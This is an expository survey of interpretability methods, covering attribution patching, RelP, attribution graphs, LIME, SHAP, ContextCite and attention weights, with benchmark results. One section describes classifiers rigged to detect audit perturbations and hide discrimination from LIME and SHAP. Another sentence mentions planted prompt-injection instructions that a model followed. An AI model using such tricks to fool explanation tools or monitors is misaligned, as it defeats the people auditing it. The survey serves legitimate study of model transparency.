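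Suppose a head's output has two numbers that change from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.2, 1.4), and the gradient is (2, −1). Patching this head should then change the logit difference by about −0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −1.0. This is gradient-times-input, with a component in place of a pixel and a second prompt in place of a black image. Neel Nanda introduced the name "attribution patching", but *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also credits the expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017.

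Attribution patching saves a lot of compute because one backward pass produces the gradient for every component. GPT-2 small, a much-studied early language model, has 144 attention heads. Patching each head on 100 pairs of prompts takes 14,400 patched runs, while attribution patching takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes. The same backward passes also produce gradients for every neuron, with almost no extra work.

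### Checking the estimate

Adebayo and colleagues had no correct saliency maps to compare theirs with. Inside a language model, though, researchers can patch a component and compare the measured effect with the gradient estimate. Being able to check the estimate may matter more than the move from pixels to components. Patching also has an advantage over blurring parts of an image, because it inserts activations that the model produces on another prompt. The measured effect still depends on which prompt that is. If the second prompt contains a random name rather than swapping the roles, the experiment instead measures what makes the model prefer Mary to a stranger.

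Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made one of the first comparisons in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They applied the estimate to edges, the connections between components, and found only a weak relation to measured effects (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the measured effects. When they moved one badly estimated edge gradually toward its patched value, the effect leveled off along the way, as it does in the saturation example. There, moving x from 0 to 2 changes f by 1, but the gradient at 0 predicts a change of 2. Moving x from 2 to 0 changes f by −1, but the gradient at 2 predicts no change. The estimates were still better at finding circuits than an established automated search that patched edges individually, so they can be useful for ranking edges even when they are poor estimates of effect size.

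Attention causes a particular kind of saturation. A head assigns each earlier word a weight between 0 and 1, and a weight close to 0 hardly responds to small changes in the score that determines it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that the score must change by about log(1/α) to make a small weight α large, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. A real patch can change the score by that much, but a gradient captures only the effect of tiny changes, so it misses the patch's effect.

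Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task, for the five components with the largest true effects. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was 15% to 22% on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and 42% to 69% on recalling facts. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was less than a quarter of the measured one. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by estimate would have missed it.

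They traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost unrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature therefore made the estimates much worse. Zhang and Wang instead compute the second term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass and doesn't require writing out H. If that term is large relative to the first, the estimate may be unreliable. They also split the patch into several small steps and correct each one. With five steps, the error for GPT-2 on the names task fell from 18% to 3%, but for Llama 3.1 8B on facts it fell only from 53% to 49%. Correcting in a single step can make the error larger, and on the names task in a small model called Pythia-410M it rose from 22% to 47%.

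Attribution patching's errors also follow a pattern that researchers can use to correct them. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error, and the same components were wrong in the same direction on prompt after prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured effects exactly on a few prompts and used the errors they found to correct the estimates on the rest. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the error in attention heads' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Attribution patching may therefore still be usable for factual completion if researchers calibrate it first.

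Good agreement between gradient-based estimates and measured effects in one model is weak evidence that they will agree in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in two models that control robots. In one model, the correlation was 0.946. In the other, changing direction words such as "left" had the largest positive estimated effect of any kind of change, but the measured effect was negative.

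### Averaging the gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output between two prompts by the gradient at the receiving component. EAP-IG brings back integrated gradients by replacing that gradient with an average along a path between the two prompts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that this reduces the saturation problem but requires more backward passes. In EAP-IG-inputs, the path runs between the prompts' input vectors. In EAP-IG-activations, it runs between two values of an internal activation, and researchers have to repeat the calculation for each layer.

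These versions are looser than the original method. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that a 2019 method called conductance had already extended integrated gradients to internal components. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change during that step, then adds the products. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. Suppose a component has a gradient of 3 in the first step, where it doesn't change, and a gradient of 1 in the second, where it changes by 2. Conductance gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, while EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient, 2, by the total change, 2, to get 4. The two methods agree when the component changes at a steady rate. Otherwise, attributions from EAP-IG-inputs need not add up as completeness requires.

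### Freezing the nonlinear parts

The other response, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It runs the model normally, then treats some of the model's nonlinear parts as constants during the backward pass. For example, many activation functions multiply their input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP holds that number fixed. It also holds fixed the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each block. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

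Many recent models also have gates, which multiply two functions of the same input and need a correction. If a gate computes 2x × 3x, its output at x = 1 is 6 and its gradient is 12, so gradient-times-input gives 12, twice the output. RelP halves the gradient at each gate, which restores the conservation rule.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. The table gives each method's correlation with the measured effects for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first.

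| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The improvement for MLP blocks in GPT-2 is large. But the correlations are lowest for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, and today's leading models are far larger. Freezing also doesn't fix saturation in general. For example, in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU is off at x = 2, and holding it off still gives x no credit.

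On a subject-verb agreement task, RelP found circuits of SAE features in a small model that were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues independently developed the same approach and applied it to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. It outperformed integrated gradients in almost every comparison and helped them show that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features.

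Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025. Their method also runs the model normally but computes gradients through a linearized copy. They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output using a few active features. For each prompt, they then froze the attention weights and the rescaling factors. This makes the connections between features linear, so the gradient gives the exact direct effect of one feature on another. A graph of these effects can show intermediate steps. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, which contribute to its answer, "Austin".

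The effects are exact only for the replacement model, and transcoders reproduce the original imperfectly, so researchers have to confirm the important steps by intervening on the original model. The method also freezes attention weights, so its graphs can't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. How much this leaves out depends on the experiment. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching whole activation vectors. But when the researchers patched only a direction they had trained for the purpose, a side effect of the patch ran largely through those weights.

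### The benchmark and its leaders

By 2025 there were many variants, and most papers tested them in their own way. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set common tasks: the names task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks a model's components or edges. The benchmark's software then keeps the top-ranked ones as the circuit C, patches everything else with activations from a second prompt, and computes the circuit's faithfulness:

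f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −2 for the fully patched model and 2.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarize the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, its f is above 1, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

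EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. Its lead over plain EAP was slight on CMD and much wider on CPR. Over 11 combinations of model and task, the two methods' CMD averaged about 0.07 and 0.08, compared with roughly 0.7 for random circuits. On CPR they scored about 1.56 and 0.93. Arora, Wu and colleagues later tested RelP on Llama. It had the best or joint best CMD on three of five tasks, but its average of 0.08 only matched plain EAP's. So the large gains in correlation with activation patching did not produce clearly better circuits.

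Surprisingly, exact patching of edges, which the gradient methods approximate, did not always perform best. It had the best CMD on the names task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit, and there exact patching did worse than chance at identifying the right edges. They suggest they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. They also note that the method measures each edge separately, while a circuit depends on many edges at once.

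Entrants in a competition later in 2025 improved on these scores, mostly by making better use of existing gradient estimates. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team averaged the rankings of several methods and raised the CPR on GPT-2's names task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of the data to another. Its CMD scores were among the best, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it did worse than plain EAP, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

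In 2026, Matryoshka Attribution took the lead on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, learns how to rank a model's components. It gives every component a score and picks a random circuit size at each training step. It then patches the components ranked too low to be in the circuit and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues proved that after one step of simple training, the expected scores are those of a version of integrated gradients, an older method. The rest of the training improves on those scores.

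A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so the score is hard to interpret as a measure of how well they explain the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose another measure, which counts correct answers and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, their method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report that a single untuned run of their method beat Matryoshka Attribution's circuits on CMD. Their method also learns a ranking, but scores sets of components together.

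Activation patching itself can mislead when components back each other up. In GPT-2, certain heads copy the right name into the answer, and backup heads take over when those are disabled. Patching the main heads therefore seems to do little damage, with a measured effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. To prevent this compensation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues held later components at their original values. The main heads then had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. A gradient estimate that perfectly matched ordinary activation patching would still rank the backups above the main heads.

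## LIME and Shapley values

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs and record how its output changes. Unlike gradient attribution, they do not need access to the model's internals, so they also work on forests of decision trees and on models that a company offers only through an online interface.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It divides an input into pieces that people can recognize, such as the words of a review or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies that each lack a random selection of pieces, runs the model f on all of them, and fits a linear model g that minimizes

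Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which pieces of the original the copy keeps. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. LIME also limits how many pieces can have a nonzero coefficient in g, often to about ten, and these coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

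In another experiment, they trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the predictions a second time may explain a little of the change, and reliance on snow is easy for LIME to reveal because snow fills whole patches of the picture. LIME has no such patch to highlight when a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", one of the paper's own examples. The linear fit can also fail if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the original input.

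### Dividing a prediction among features

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes to the output. If v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in the set S, and there are M features, then feature i gets

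φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if features A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. If A is added first, the output stays at 0 until B raises it to 1. If B is added first, A raises it to 1. Each feature's Shapley value, its average contribution over the two orders, is therefore 0.5. But a model that outputs 1 if either feature is present also gives each of them 0.5, because whichever is added first raises the output to 1 and the other changes nothing. So does a model that adds 0.5 for each feature present. Removing A from an input that has both would lower the output to 0 in the first model, leave it at 1 in the second and lower it to 0.5 in the third. *InstaSHAP* (2025) shows that,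 in general, SHAP cannot distinguish features that work only together from features that duplicate each other.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus a constant baseline must equal the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

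LIME can break the first condition. In the model that needs both A and B, if all four possible copies have equal weight, LIME's best linear fit gives each feature 0.5 and has a constant of −0.25, so it predicts 0.75 for the original input instead of 1. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the two features get 0.67 each, so the explanation depends on a weighting the user chooses. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes this kind of regression return Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. With 20 features there are over a million sets to try, so in practice the software samples them.

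The proof doesn't specify how to define v(S). Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP usually replaces them with values from other records, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

### Classifiers built to deceive

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the unrealistic combinations of feature values that both methods create when they alter records. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies, then used a discriminatory classifier for the real records and a harmless one for the copies. The explanations from LIME and SHAP therefore mostly reflected the harmless classifier.

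The discriminating classifier used only race on the data for 6,172 Florida defendants (the COMPAS data) and on crime data from 1,994 US communities, and only gender on 1,000 German loan applications. The harmless classifier used a single innocuous feature. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack shifted importance away from race or gender. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the discriminating one.

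| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the discriminating ones, but they did not fool SHAP. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless classifier combined two features, with the attack succeeding in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. An auditor with real records could have caught all of these classifiers by comparing decisions across groups, without an explanation method. So a harmless-looking explanation from a company with something to hide is weak evidence, but the experiment shows little about how well LIME and SHAP describe models that haven't been rigged.

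### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved a limit that applies to such models too. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, except that the baseline can be an average over some data instead of a single input. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but the theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient.

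The user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved by up to some amount δ and the others stayed the same. For example, would a higher income raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan? Or does the output respond to this feature at all? The user has two hypotheses and must choose between them from the scores alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of choosing correctly under each hypothesis, for the least favorable model that fits it. The theorem states that

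sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin flip already achieves 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline data include values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that, for either hypothesis, the class of possible models includes ones that behave as the hypothesis describes within that range and follow any function made of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not.

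Completeness causes trouble even in a model with one feature. Suppose two models score applicants for approval based on income, and both give 0.3 at the baseline of $20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of $50,000. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be 0.2 in both. But in the first model the score rises steadily with income, while in the second it climbs to 0.6 at $40,000 and then falls, passing 0.5 at $50,000. Income therefore gets the same attribution in both models, although a raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second.

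The guarantee concerns the worst case, which real training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the methods on both kinds of question. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel. They recommend running the model repeatedly on the changes that the user cares about. In one example, with ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in a pixel moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

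A feature can even get a Shapley value of zero when it alone determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples. A simple one has two yes-or-no features, A and B. The model outputs 1 whenever A is yes. When A is no, it outputs 2 if B is yes and −2 if B is no. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, then for an input where both features are yes, A gets a Shapley value of 0 and B gets 0.5, although A alone guarantees the output of 1. Learning A raises the expected output by 0.5 if A comes before B and lowers it by 0.5 if A comes after B, so the effects cancel.

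### Narrower questions and simpler models

Defenders reply that any tool fails in some cases. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* compares explanation methods to a toaster that once gave its owner a shock but is still worth having. This is a fair point, but users also need to know when a method will fail.

A more useful reply is to ask narrower questions. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the p-value, which are useful only if people know what question they answer. A counterfactual explanation meets this standard because it shows what would have to change for the decision to be different. Bordt and colleagues don't think feature attributions do, because different methods give very different answers about which features are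 important. Their argument is a better defense of explanation in general than of SHAP.

Another reply is to use simpler models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone left possible. An explanation can meet this definition while ruling out very little. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative when the depth has a known limit. A tree with K levels of questions can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so its behavior on some inputs constrains its behavior on others.

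A model can be a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and still not be simple in this sense. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such a model, but if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged, you can't infer anything about the contribution of an income of $51,000 from that of $50,000.

### Loans and other tables of data

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Günther and colleagues note that scholars are still debating what the EU's data protection law and AI Act require. Shapley values look well suited to the American requirement because they rank the reasons for a single decision. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) presents them as the explanation method in an approach meant to comply with regulation.

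Shapley values are easy to interpret for a linear credit score with independent features. Each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average. If each year in the same job adds 2 points to the score and the average is 8 years, an applicant with 3 years gets −10 for that feature.

But real features are seldom independent. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the blog of Bank of England staff, warns that popular methods assume independence and that practitioners often overlook the textbooks' caveats about this. Suppose a model uses only income, but every applicant's credit limit rises and falls exactly with income. One applicant's income puts the score 1 point above average. Interventional Shapley values, which fill in missing features as if they were independent, assign 1 point to income and 0 to the credit limit. Conditional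 Shapley values, which fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones, assign 0.5 to each.

Interventional values seem better for showing which features the model used, but computing them requires running the model on incomes and credit limits that never occur together. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. Conditional values can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, which might be useful to someone looking for stand-ins for race. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers state in their papers which version they compute.

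Rankings are also unreliable when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking can then be both faithful and stable. One model may rely on income and the next on the credit limit, so a faithful ranking has to change even though the data barely differ.

A ranking of reasons also doesn't tell applicants how to get approved next time. In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, slides on the website of the US insurance regulators' association, Sheh cautions that SHAP's estimate is valid only for the specific case. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Freiesleben and colleagues that such explanations aren't enough for contesting a decision.

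### Which passages did the answer rely on?

Researchers have applied LIME's procedure to the documents that a language model reads before it answers. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) tried to find the sentences that caused a model's statement, which may differ from the sentences that support it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads causes the resulting error but doesn't support it.

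ContextCite takes an answer the model has already written and randomly deletes sentences from the documents, each with probability one half. It then computes the probability p that the model would still give that answer, converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), and repeats this with other random selections. It fits a linear model to these values with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough because only two sentences mattered much.

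ContextCite clearly reuses an old method under a new name, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it builds on LIME and SHAP. It differs from LIME mainly in that it gives all the altered copies equal weight, however much text they lack, and predicts log-odds.

The ContextCite paper tested the method on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarization. One test deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time and using gradients. Both tests measure the effect of deleting sentences, which is also what the method measures, so its scores have a clearer meaning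 than most uses of SHAP.

Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers better when it was given only the sentences ContextCite scored highest than when it was given the whole text. When an attacker had planted instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

The problem with A and B remains, however, because a linear fit divides the credit between two passages whether they state the same fact or the answer needs both. The model may also know the fact from training, in which case deleting the passage changes little. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines this situation.

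Another limitation is the amount of computation required. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents that had a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each statement. With fewer runs than sentences, the data alone cannot determine the scores, and the result depends on LASSO's assumption that few sentences matter. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) adapts the idea to models available only through a company's interface, and chooses deletions by balancing exploration against use of what earlier runs revealed. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), instead learns to predict the effects of deletions from the model's attention weights, and achieves comparable quality with much less computation.

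## Attention weights as explanations

AT2 relies on attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Before large language models, many researchers took such weights to show directly which words a model had used.

### How a classifier weights its words

Researchers first developed attention for translation systems and soon added it to text classifiers. In these classifiers, an encoder turns each word t into a vector hₜ, and a small trained component gives each vector a score sₜ. The scores determine the attention weights αₜ, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the vectors:

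αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

h = Σ αₜhₜ

The first formula, called softmax, makes the weights positive and add up to 1. If the words in "a dull film" score 0, 2 and 1, their weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the classifier receives 0.09 h(a) + 0.67 h(dull) + 0.24 h(film).

Shading each word by its weight produces a heat map, but a dark shade doesn't show that the word was important. The network multiplies each word's vector by its weight, so when "dull" is darkest, the map seems to explain why the classifier called the review negative. However, each vector also contains information about other words. The encoder was often a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions and carries information along as it goes, so the vector at "film" may already contain much of what matters about "dull".

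### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the heat maps on ten English-language datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short texts.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For long film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44, so the rankings agreed on the order of 72% of pairs. Across the datasets, the average τ for BiLSTM models ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, and the results for deletion were similar. When an encoder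 that processes each word separately replaced the BiLSTM, τ with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the BiLSTM mixes information between words.

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or deletion as the correct answer, so weak agreement alone can't prove that attention is wrong. In their other experiment, which needed no such comparison, they kept the trained model and the word vectors fixed and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the model put most weight on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The search moved the weight to "was", and the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed that output by only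 0.006.

"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. It measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of weights are identical and 0.69 if they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights for these records did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record are enough to indicate diabetes.

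The formula for attention shows how this can happen. The model's output depends on Σ αₜzₜ, where zₜ is the evidence the classifier reads from the vector at word t. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both give z = −4.6, the output is 0.01 however the weights are divided between them. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, cites later work by Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder that found roughly this situation in trained models, where all the words had about the same influence on the prediction.

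Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In models that attend to whole sentences, neither deletion changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. When only one deletion changed it, that was usually the deletion of the highest weight. They also deleted weights from highest to lowest until the decision changed. This usually took fewer deletions than a random order, but in 10 of 16 models a gradient-based order took even fewer for more than half of the texts. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain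 and Wallace's paper.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search chose weights separately for each text, detached from the component that normally computes them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to preserve a single output. Its success is unsurprising, and perhaps no trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation", not the only one. If a review contains two damning sentences and a model attends to the first, its attention weights are not a false explanation just because the second sentence would have sufficed.

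In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first checks whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the models with equal weights on every word and compared F1, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1. For telling world news from business news, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped this dataset and a similar one about sports. For identifying patients with diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

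Next, they retrained the original model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights for those patients are weaker evidence.

They then trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending to different words. It minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

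where a larger λ pushes the two models' attention further apart. The second model had to produce its weights with one trained component for all texts, instead of choosing them text by text. On long film reviews, it matched the original's F1 with an average JSD of 0.405. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed that models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, but they found that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated the effect. On single sentences from film reviews, though, the second model could change its attention almost without limit.

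Their last test used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. If attention picks out informative words, the weights should help this model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
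| The simple model's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every dataset, while the second model's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews, so attention isn't arbitrary. But the simple model is a different network from the BiLSTM. Its success shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, not that the BiLSTM relied on them.

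### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether people want explanations to be plausible, meaning convincing, or faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction central in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, if a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge given a convincing but false account of the model's reasons may be worse off than a judge given no explanation.

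Human approval therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that better user decisions can't either. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also rejected tests that compare an explanation with the words human annotators had marked as important.

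They showed that tests without human judgment also rest on assumptions. Jain and Wallace's search assumes that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is similar. The imitation test assumes that two models with the same predictions work in the same way. If that is false, each model's attention might be faithful to that model, and the difference between them would not prove either unfaithful.

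Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples to every method, because an explanation simplifies the model and must be wrong somewhere. They recommended measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The later studies that Bibal and colleagues surveyed give this advice some support. One study found that in classifiers that read a single text, attention acts as a simple gate and doesn't explain the model's reasoning. But in BERT, some attention heads consistently link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they refer to. Attention isn't always a plausible explanation either, since a group led by Akash Kumar Mohankumar found that much of it went to punctuation on several datasets.

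Researchers now apply the same distinction to explanations that language models write themselves. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these explanations can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computation behind an answer. It also warns that different tests of faithfulness can lead to different conclusions, so how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem.

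### Attention patterns as hypotheses

Some applied researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the sentences of a legal case that receive the most attention as an explanation for which laws a model predicts are relevant, and tests the explanation by removing those sentences.

Large language models have many attention heads in every layer, each with its own weights, so there is no single heat map. Researchers more often ask what one head does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes pictures of attention as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model. The usual intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace a head's output with zeros or an average value and measure the change in performance.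 They can also use activation patching.

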